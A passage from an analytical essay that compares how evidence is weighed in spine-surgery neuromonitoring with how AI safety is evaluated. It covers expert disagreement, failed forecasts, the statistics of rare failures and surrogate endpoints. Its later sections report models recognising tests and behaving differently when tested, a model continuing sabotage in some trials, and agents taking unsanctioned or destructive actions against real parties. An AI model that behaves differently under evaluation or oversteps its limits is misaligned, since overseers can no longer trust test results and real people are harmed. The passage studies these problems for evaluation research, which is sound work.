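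Other panels also make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Chong and colleagues examined 202 recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of the 151 strong ones rested on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies at all. Where there were some studies, about seven in ten of these recommendations fitted one of the five situations in which GRADE accepts them, usually the life-threatening one, but no guideline mentioned any of these situations. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, which covers 7,582 recommendations by American medical societies from 2019 to 2023, reports that three-quarters of the strong ones had evidence rated weaker than the recommendation. These exceptions do not justify every mismatch. In *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, reviewers judged 91 of 104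 mismatches acceptable in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine.

Chong and colleagues give several reasons why panels do this. Some members are convinced that a treatment works however the evidence is rated, and some worry that clinicians will ignore a conditional recommendation. The worry has some basis, because strong recommendations from the World Health Organization are adopted more often than weak ones. But if a panel makes a recommendation stronger to get attention, its strength no longer reflects how sure the panel is.

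### Specialty, income and liability

American neurologists and neurosurgeons reached opposite conclusions about monitoring, which suggests that a specialist's view of it depends partly on the specialty. Money and the law may also matter. Bible and Goss (2022), in *To Use or Not Use Intraoperative Neuromonitoring*, asked American spine surgeons to rate five reasons for using monitoring on a scale from 1 to 10. Legal concerns had the highest average rating (7.4), followed by reassurance for the surgeon (6.2) and the belief that monitoring affects patients' outcomes (5.2). Patients' expectations and hospital rules mattered little.

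Only 193 of the 1,101 surgeons whom Bible and Goss contacted completed the survey (one of their tables gives 293), and surgeons with a grievance about lawsuits may have been more likely to reply. A score of 5.2 also doesn't mean that surgeons think monitoring is useless. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the popularity of monitoring as evidence that surgeons have confidence in it.

The law can also create agreement. Bible and Goss describe a case about carbon dioxide monitors in anaesthesia, in which the court based the standard of care partly on guidelines that encouraged but did not require the monitors, and partly on other hospitals' use of them. In the same way, a recommendation to monitor nerves can become a legal duty even if the panel attaches a disclaimer. Surgeons then monitor to protect themselves, and the next panel sees that nearly everyone uses the technique. This could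 happen even if monitoring had never prevented an injury.

Some evidence counts against the legal explanation. If surgeons monitored because they feared lawsuits, they should monitor less in states that limit malpractice claims. Bible and Goss found no significant difference between those states and the others in the share of surgeons who rarely or never used monitoring. But at most about one surgeon in six fell into that group, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Surgeons also monitor more when the risk is higher. 90% do so when correcting deformities of the chest and lower back, 76% for disc surgery in the neck when the patient has myelopathy, and 17% for a simple lumbar laminectomy. This pattern fits a belief in monitoring, but it also fits a fear of lawsuits, because the risk of a lawsuit rises with the risk of injury.

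Financial interests can bias opinion for or against monitoring. Of the surgeons surveyed, 79% relied on an outside monitoring company, and 23% knew of conflicts of interest between surgeons and such companies in their region. Some companies charge high fees and pass part of the money back to the surgeon or hospital. Insurers save money whenever they can call monitoring unnecessary or investigational, so their medical advisers are no more neutral than those of monitoring companies. Depending on the operation, between 16% and 52% of the surgeons routinely used monitoring where major insurers do not usually cover it.

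### The people who know the technique best

In many American operations, a technologist sits in the operating room while a supervising professional interprets the nerve signals over the internet, sometimes for several operations at once. The American Society of Neurophysiological Monitoring endorsed this arrangement in a 2018 guideline, which set a telephone line to the surgical team as the minimum means of communication.

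Skinner, Aydinlar and colleagues (2019), in *Is the new ASNM intraoperative neuromonitoring supervision "guideline" a trustworthy guideline?*, argue that the guideline is not trustworthy by the standards the US Institute of Medicine published in 2011, which require a systematic review of the evidence and a comparison of benefits and harms. They say the ASNM provided neither, did not disclose possible ties to the remote monitoring industry, and did not seek the views of surgeons and anaesthetists, who would have to communicate with remote supervisors. They conclude that the guideline mainly protects the industry's business model.

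The procedural complaints are serious, but the charge about motive goes beyond the evidence, because a missing disclosure does not show that there was something to hide. The critics' case against the telephone is also indirect, since it relies on trials in which stroke patients did worse when a distant specialist advised by phone instead of by video. A stroke specialist needs to see the patient, whereas a monitoring supervisor mostly reads signals, which can be sent well over the internet. The critics have interests too, since most of them work in hospitals, which would gain from a rule that favoured on-site supervisors.

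A common reply to worries about bias is that the people who know a technique best are usually the ones who practise it. This dispute is a good example. The 38 people who signed the critique include some of the best-known advocates of nerve monitoring, such as Sala, whose study of spinal cord tumours is among the best evidence for it. Their experience of alerts led them to ask how a stranger on the telephone, who is also watching other operations, could tell a loose electrode from a failing spinal cord. A panel without practitioners would have been free of their bias but might never have thought to ask.

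A better arrangement is for practitioners to explain how alerts arise and what surgeons can do about them, and for people with no stake in the answer to rate the evidence. AO Spine partly did this by vetting its members' financial and intellectual interests and bringing in outside methodologists with no conflicts to help with the reviews. But the clinicians did the voting, and they called the evidence moderate after the formal assessment had rated it low.

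### How often AI safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. To do that, they needed to know which proposals experts prefer, but the experts seldom agreed.

They used a Claude model to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the ten independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

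| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed no more often than they would have by chance, and discussion did not change that. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher still felt strongly after the discussion. Two people who discuss a question may come to agree with each other without getting any closer to what another pair would conclude.

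To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. They think the method slightly understates agreement, but the figure depends on which pairs they dropped, and other random choices at one stage would have given between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, and three together supplied 79. The best AI model they tested in 2026 matched the answers 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance.

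The 77% agreement is for cases that Baig and colleagues selected because an expert found them easy, so it isn't the rate at which safety researchers agree about safety research in general. The low figures may also overstate disagreement, because a single model wrote all the proposals and most scored 2 or 3, so they often differed little in quality.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Careful reading would fix both problems, which correspond to errors in summarising studies. In 23% the researchers expected different results, for instance about whether a technique would still work in new situations, and only an experiment can settle that. In another 21% they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. No experiment would settle that, because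 they disagreed about what to value. A vote on the overall score does not show which of these reasons explains a disagreement, and neither does the AO Spine vote on whether monitoring's benefits outweigh its harms.

### Experts' forecasts against a trial

Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, so there is no way to tell which researchers were right. A randomised study of programmers addressed a different question, but its forecasts could be checked against results. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks on software projects they knew well, 246 in all. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use the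 tools for it.

The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Machine learning experts, who had read a detailed description of the study, predicted a 38% cut, and economists predicted 39%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The experts could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. Under the study's formula, an expert who gave the economists' average forecast would have earned about $18, and one who predicted no effect would have earned about $49.

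Three groups with different training all predicted that AI would make programmers faster, and all three were wrong. Earlier experiments, many of which used small artificial tasks, had reported a speedup, and the groups may have relied on the same results. Adding more experts who relied on those results would have made the forecast look more certain without making it more accurate.

Even after finishing the study, the developers still wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. None of them had seen how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it. Similarly, when a patient wakes up well after an alert, the surgeon doesn't see what would have happened without the alert.

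The trial's result may understate how much AI helped with the developers' work as a whole. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. Holding back tasks does not explain the developers' forecasting errors, because they made their forecasts about the tasks they submitted.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150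 to $50 an hour. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, perhaps by much more than the trial could detect.

The experts' forecasts about early 2025 remain wrong, but anyone who assumed the first trial's result would hold permanently for AI tools would also have been wrong within a year. The developers' forecasts in the later study were also somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous analyst TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. People may be better at identifying where a tool helps most than at estimating the size of the benefit.

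METR went back to asking people when its trial ran into trouble. Its survey, published in May, asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work was with AI, which can differ from how much faster it was (METR, 2026). The answers help show how people use the tools, but they are the same kind of judgement that had proved wrong when tested a year earlier.

It is hard to see why safety experts would forecast better than these groups did. The developers were judging work they did every day, whereas hardly anyone has experience of the rare, severe failures that AI safety measures are supposed to prevent. Safety experts might still do better, since these groups were forecasting programming speed rather than safety.

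### Getting better judgements from experts

The developers' mistake suggests that trust in an expert's opinion should depend on what feedback the expert has had. Surgeons quickly learn whether a signal returns after they remove a rod, so their opinion about what caused an alert deserves a lot of weight. Their opinion about prevention deserves much less, because they never learn which patients would have been paralysed without the alert. People who try to break AI filters also find out within seconds whether an attack works, so they are good judges of how easy a filter is to get around, but not of how many real attacks it has prevented.

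Experts should also record their judgments before they hear from one another. Baig and colleagues collected individual scores first and kept the two pairs apart. Without those steps, no one could tell that discussion did not raise overall agreement. Their method resembles established techniques such as Delphi, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. The AO Spine panel used a version of Delphi, and its anonymous votes protected members from pressure, but the guideline reports only one set of votes for each question, so readers cannot tell how much members disagreed before they met.

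Numerical estimates would also help. The whole AO Spine panel could agree that the benefits of monitoring are "large" even if one member thought it prevents 20% of injuries and another thought it prevents 90%. If each member had written down a percentage, readers could have seen the spread, and a later study could have shown who was closest. AI developers could do this more easily than surgeons, because their tests take days or weeks. Before each test of a new monitor, a company could ask its own staff and some outsiders to predict the result, then publish the forecasts with the result. After a few dozen tests, the record would show whose judgement to trust when no test is possible.

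Disclosure of interests is necessary, but it works best for interests that only some of the experts have. Any operating surgeon can be sued, so a disclosure form does not help readers tell which surgeons fear a lawsuit. Likewise, everyone on an AI company's safety team may own its shares and want the next model to come out on time. The team can declare this, but readers would still lack an outside opinion. To provide one, the company would have to give outsiders the same access to the evidence as the team and publish their votes even when they disagree with the team's.

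## Rare outcomes and substitute outcomes

Paralysis after spine surgery is rare, and the AI failures that worry people most are rarer still. Their rarity makes experts' forecasts hard to check and means that trials must be very large. Researchers can run bigger tests, or they can measure something more common and hope it stands in for the harm.

### How many patients a trial needs

Let *p*₁ be the deficit rate without monitoring and *p*₂ the rate with it. A randomised trial with two equal groups needs about

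*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in each group. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false positive at 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the assumed difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two rates. If monitoring halves the risk, the formula gives these numbers:

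| Deficits without monitoring | Deficits with monitoring | Patients per group | Deficits expected in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 60 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 | 70 |

At any of these rates the trial needs 60 or 70 deficits, and it must enrol enough patients to produce them.

The most dangerous operations therefore need the smallest trials, but they are also where surgeons are least willing to go without a monitor. Zanin and colleagues cite a series of 91 patients with spinal tumours, in which 14.5% of the unmonitored patients and 8.3% of the monitored ones had a new or worse deficit. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 410 patients per group. That is a lot for one hospital. The records behind Sala and Bricolo's study cover 351 patients with tumours inside the cord. Surgeons would be more willing to randomise patients having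 discs removed from the neck, where the risk is about 0.2%, but that trial would need 47,000 patients, more than twice as many as the Danish oximetry trial enrolled.

A trial looks more practical when the outcome occurs in 1% of patients. One surgeon's series of deformity operations, described below, included 1,106 patients over about eight years. At that pace, 14 such surgeons could supply the 9,400 patients needed in roughly five years, if they agreed to leave half of the patients unmonitored.

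Halving the risk is also a generous assumption. In the economic model that Zanin and colleagues describe, monitoring is worth its cost if the team prevents more than 14.2% of the injuries that trigger an alert. For patients with a 5% risk, preventing that share would lower the risk to about 4.3%. A trial would need more than 15,000 patients per group to detect this reduction, compared with 900 to detect a halving, so a trial of realistic size could easily miss a benefit that justified the cost.

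### When nothing goes wrong

AI developers often have a null result to interpret: they ran a set of dangerous prompts and the model failed on none of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean run satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

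For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a 1983 medical paper titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Traynelis and colleagues reviewed 720 neck operations done without monitoring and found no lasting deficits. The rule puts the upper bound on the risk at 3/720, or about 0.42%, which is above the 0.3% at which monitoring becomes worthwhile in the economic model. The absence of lasting deficits is reassuring, but it can't show that the risk is below that threshold.

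To put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on an AI model's failure rate, a developer needs about 300,000 test prompts without a failure. With only 100,000 prompts, a model that fails at exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of showing no failures. At that rate, a service that handled ten million such requests a day would still fail about 100 times daily.

### What 520 clean prompts are worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Her main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model fails on either 0.1% of such prompts or 0.05%, and nobody knows which. The worse model would get through all 520 without a failure 59.4% of the time, and the better one 77.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

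[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77.

A pass multiplies the odds that the developer has the worse model by 0.77, so someone who put the probability at 50% before the test should put it at about 44% afterwards. The change is small because both models usually pass.

The test would still separate the two models poorly if Kaur had set the rates further apart by choosing a lower failure rate for the better model. Even if that model never fails, the ratio is only 0.59, and the person who began at 50% ends at 37%.

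The same algebra gives the number of prompts needed to reach a chosen standard. If the better model fails *r* times as often as the worse one, a clean run halves the odds of the worse model when

*n* ≈ 0.69 / [*p*(1 − *r*)],

where *p* is the worse model's failure rate and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With *r* at one half and 100,000 prompts, the boundary is at *p* = 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, even a perfect score on all 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds. Setting the better model's rate to zero lowers the boundary only to 0.7 in 100,000.

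The same small test is quite informative about common failures. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure reduce the odds that it has the higher rate by a factor of about 14. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and she is right. Comparing two models is harder than setting a limit on one model's failure rate, and she needs 4,670 prompts per model to tell a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate. The surgical trial's number is the same because it comes from the same formula, but a developer can run 9,400 prompts much faster than a hospital can enrol 9,400 patients.

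Kaur assumes that developers can afford at most 100,000 prompts, and that limit may be too low. After security incidents during its own tests, Anthropic had a Claude model review 9.2 million transcripts. Ten million clean, independent prompts would lower the boundary to 1.4 in ten million. But the grading would have to be extremely accurate, because a grader that missed half of the failures would double that rate.

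A test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply can provide more evidence than a larger number of weaker tests. Suppose a week-long campaign by skilled attackers makes 90% of dangerous models misbehave, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean results to match that using prompts that trigger misbehaviour 0.1% of the time in dangerous models and 0.05% in acceptable ones. If the attackers instead succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. Five such failures are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

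These percentages are illustrative. To measure real ones, a developer would need a model known to be dangerous for the first figure and an acceptable model for the second. Each campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

### The billion-hour problem

Engineers had already met this problem in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the last faults to remove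 are the ones that appear most rarely.

Such a strict requirement can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a rate of one failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A widely used AI model has the same problem, because even a tiny failure rate can lead to failures over a huge number of uses.

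Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a failure-free test says about the future. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for a further time *t* after a clean test of length *t*₀ is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When the future period *t* is as long as the failure-free test period *t*₀, the probability of no further failure is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. The same holds for 100,000 prompts. The result depends on how one represents ignorance before the test, but the paper shows that other reasonable choices don't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Someone who wants to expect a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must have expected nearly that many before the test began.

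A developer might base that belief on its record with earlier products. With the same starting ignorance, *n* successes in *n* attempts give a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. After nine safe models, the tenth would still have a one in eleven chance of being unsafe. This calculation assumes that the tenth model is similar to the first nine, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

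### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these calculations count independent trials. Test writers often produce prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of roughly 2%, compared with 0.6% for the full count.

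Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports worse-than-refusal answers on 4 of 328 prompts. The company sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts produced at least one bad answer. Readers therefore can't calculate how often an answer was bad, which is the rate relevant to users.

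Anthropic withheld the results of one set of tests partly because it did not trust them to represent a model's behaviour in real situations. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes tests of whether the model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The tests were many variants of three scenarios. The model often wrote that it was being tested in all three, so adding more variants would have done little to make the results more trustworthy.

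### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a spinal cord does not. Suppose a model fails on 1% of dangerous requests in real use, but recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1%, and its chance of passing 520 prompts rises from 0.5% to 59%. If it recognises every test, it always passes. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts in both testing and real use would pass only 7% of the time. A perfect score would therefore be more likely to come from the more dangerous of the two models, and adding prompts would make a perfect score more misleading.

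Models can recognise tests fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell apart 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. All three companies have since released stronger models.

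The scores are only a rough guide to recognition in practice. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic, and the style of the model that wrote a transcript influenced the judgements. Li and colleagues also asked the question outright, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

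Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it recognises that it is being tested, but this misses any recognition the model leaves out of its text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, a figure that includes unwritten recognition. The rate was higher in scenarios such as resisting shutdown, where an honest result matters most.

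Reading a model's answers can miss nearly all of its awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six publicly downloadable models. In every model they found a pattern that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of the answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the pattern barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Part of the pattern may reflect only the difference between benchmark questions and casual chat, but a model's not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it has not detected one.

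It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mention a test refuse more often and get inflated safety scores. Suspecting a test may make models more careful, or an obviously harmful request may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. To find out, Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of eight downloadable models, or removed such remarks, and compared the answers on four benchmarks (*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, 2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effects were small at most. It also cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which similar edits changed how often models took covert actions.

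Some of the disagreement may come from treating all suspicion alike. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a Qwen model complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. An average over both kinds of suspicion could be close to zero even if each had a large effect. Heidari and colleagues' results also make the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found less reassuring, because deleting a sentence about a test does not delete whatever the model has recognised internally.

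A model that believes it is being tested might behave worse, since it may take more risks if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July. It is less clear whether the same belief explains this incident, because the institute deliberately gives agents access to the open internet in such tests, but the agents may still have thought their targets were part of the exercise.

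These studies make it unsafe to treat a clean result as if the test prompts were a random sample of real use, though they do not justify assuming that models always behave better in tests. In an April 2026 assessment, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued an act of sabotage that a test had set up, while Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. The institute advised caution because models increasingly recognise tests and because it had covered a limited range of misbehaviour. This caution applies most strongly to the Opus 4.7 result, since the Mythos Preview result at least shows that the test could elicit the behaviour from some model.

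### Outcomes that stand in for others

When a harm is rare, researchers can count a more frequent event that seems to lead to it. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, or substitute outcome. For example, they use blood pressure in place of strokes, and in spine surgery they might use a recovered nerve signal in place of a prevented deficit.

A good substitute has to do more than predict the harm. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that it should also account for the treatment's whole effect on the harm. Patients with the same substitute result should then have the same risk of harm whether or not they had the treatment. In practice, the most convincing support for a substitute comes from several randomised trials that measured both outcomes and found that treatments with a larger effect on the substitute also had a larger effect on the harm.

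The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed what can happen without such support. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, but the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that nobody knew whether this prevented deaths. According to the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* abstract, the organisers first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, and randomised only the patients in whom it did. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the substitute outcome, suppression of extra beats, before randomisation.

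Journal Watch (1991) gives the final result for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, yet a doctor who watched only the heart traces would have seen patients improving. The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the beat count did not capture.

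### Does a recovered signal mean a prevented injury?

The surgical series mentioned earlier tested the first requirement, prediction. Lee, Lenke and colleagues (*Does an improvement in cord-level intraoperative neuromonitoring data lead to a reduced risk of deficits*) followed one surgeon's 1,106 deformity operations from 2015 to 2023. In 53 of them the monitoring team lost signals from the spinal cord, and the surgeon intervened every time. Lee and colleagues compared patients' leg strength the day after surgery with their strength before it.

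| Signals after the intervention | Patients | New deficit the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered fully | 28 | 3 (11%) |
| Recovered partly | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Did not recover | 8 | 8 (100%) |

The pattern is strong, even though the last group is so small that its true rate could be as low as 69%. It is also more convincing than the opposite pattern in the much smaller set of Loyola records, which included weakness from single nerve roots. Signal recovery after an alert is therefore a good sign for the patient.

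Lee and colleagues describe full recovery as an "absolute risk reduction" of 89.3%. That term normally means the difference in risk between people who received a treatment and people who did not, but all 53 of these patients were treated. Because of the treatment paradox, the table would look the same whether the interventions had rescued many patients or none.

Signal recovery can also fail as a substitute outcome, as extra heartbeats did. Some anaesthetics weaken motor signals, so an anaesthetist who reduces the dose may bring a signal back without helping the cord. Loosening a rod may also restore the signal, but by relieving the cord. Both responses count equally as signal recovery, although only loosening the rod protects the patient.

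Researchers could compare responses fairly by randomising patients after an alert, for example between two blood pressure targets. To detect a rise in full signal recovery from 53% to 70%, they would need about 125 patients with alerts in each group. Finding that many would take about 5,200 operations at the alert rate in Lee and colleagues' series. If the trial also recorded deficits, it would begin to show whether responses that restore more signals prevent more injuries. Settling that would take more patients, because validating a substitute outcome usually requires the kind of large trial it was meant to replace.

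### What a benchmark score stands in for

A safety benchmark is a substitute outcome too. A company counts harmful answers to test prompts because it can't wait until people have been harmed and count them. The score is useful only if test failures predict failures in use, failures in use lead to harm, and changes that improve the score also reduce harm. The heart drugs failed the last condition because they reduced extra heartbeats without making patients safer. A change to an AI model can fail it too. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse the exact phrasings in a benchmark while it still answers the same requests in the past tense or in another language, which improves the score without making users safer.

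Kaur measured part of the first link. She compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. On a text similarity scale, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real questions. This difference is expected, since most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The benchmark prompts need to be compared with real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Without evidence connecting the two sets, a clean result on the benchmark prompts does not limit how often a model might fail on real attackers' requests.

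A recent case shows how weak the link between a substitute outcome and actual harm can be. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in its alignment tests than models from other developers, though it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Mythos 5 was the model in AISI's July incident. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. One incident doesn't invalidate the June tests, just as a deficit in 3 of 28 patients doesn't make signal recovery meaningless. AISI had deliberately used permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, and Mythos 5 may still have been safer than other developers' models. But its favourable ranking was a poor guide to how much damage it could do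 when it misbehaved.

For common harms, developers could use data they already hold to check whether models with better benchmark scores do less harm in use. They could compare the scores of a dozen released models with each model's rate of confirmed harmful answers per million real conversations. They would also need to check whether a change that improves one model's score reduces its rate of harmful answers, because differences between models may have other causes. But a catastrophe that has never happened has no harm rate to compare with the scores. Developers can use near misses, such as an agent stopped while copying passwords, but these are also a substitute outcome, and nobody knows how many of them correspond to one disaster.

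## Randomised experiments on AI safety measures

Many AI failures short of catastrophe are common enough to count in a trial. Surgical trials randomly assign patients, or sometimes whole operating theatres, but AI experiments can assign a wider range of units, listed below.

| What researchers assign | Question the comparison answers | What tends to spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| People, with or without AI access | How much does AI change what people can do? | People in the control group use AI anyway |
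| Conversations or accounts, with a safeguard on or off | Does the safeguard reduce harmful answers in real use? | Blocked users try again |
| Organisations, adopting a measure at different dates | Does adopting it reduce incidents? | Few organisations, and other changes at the same time |
| Copies of a model in a simulated task | Does a new fact, instruction or monitor change what happens? | The model recognises the simulation |
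| Training runs, with or without a method | Does the method change the model's behaviour? | Researchers report the luckiest of many runs |

### People with and without AI access

Most of the published trials randomly assign people to groups. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in the summer of 2025 about 16 studies. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials comparing people with and without AI access, which researchers call human uplift studies. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

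*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials on a hazardous subject, held in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants, 153 people with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model a risky virology procedure. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

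Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it, and outside forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. As in METR's trial with programmers, experts expected too much of AI.

With so few completions, the success rate with AI could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. For the three core tasks, the model's estimate was 1.32. If that is the true effect, a trial would need about 2,500 people per group to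 confirm it, according to the formula for surgical trials, which is more than thirty times as many as took part.

AI looks more helpful when novices work only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that answering questions correctly is a poor proxy for being able to do the work in a laboratory.

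The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety filters for every participant who used them, so the trial measures a risk but cannot show whether a safeguard works. Testing the filters would require a third group using the same models with the filters on. The difference between the two AI groups would be the filters' preventive benefit. That benefit would be small among novices if unfiltered models hardly help them, but it might be large among trained biologists, whom the trial did not include.

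### Keeping the comparison fair

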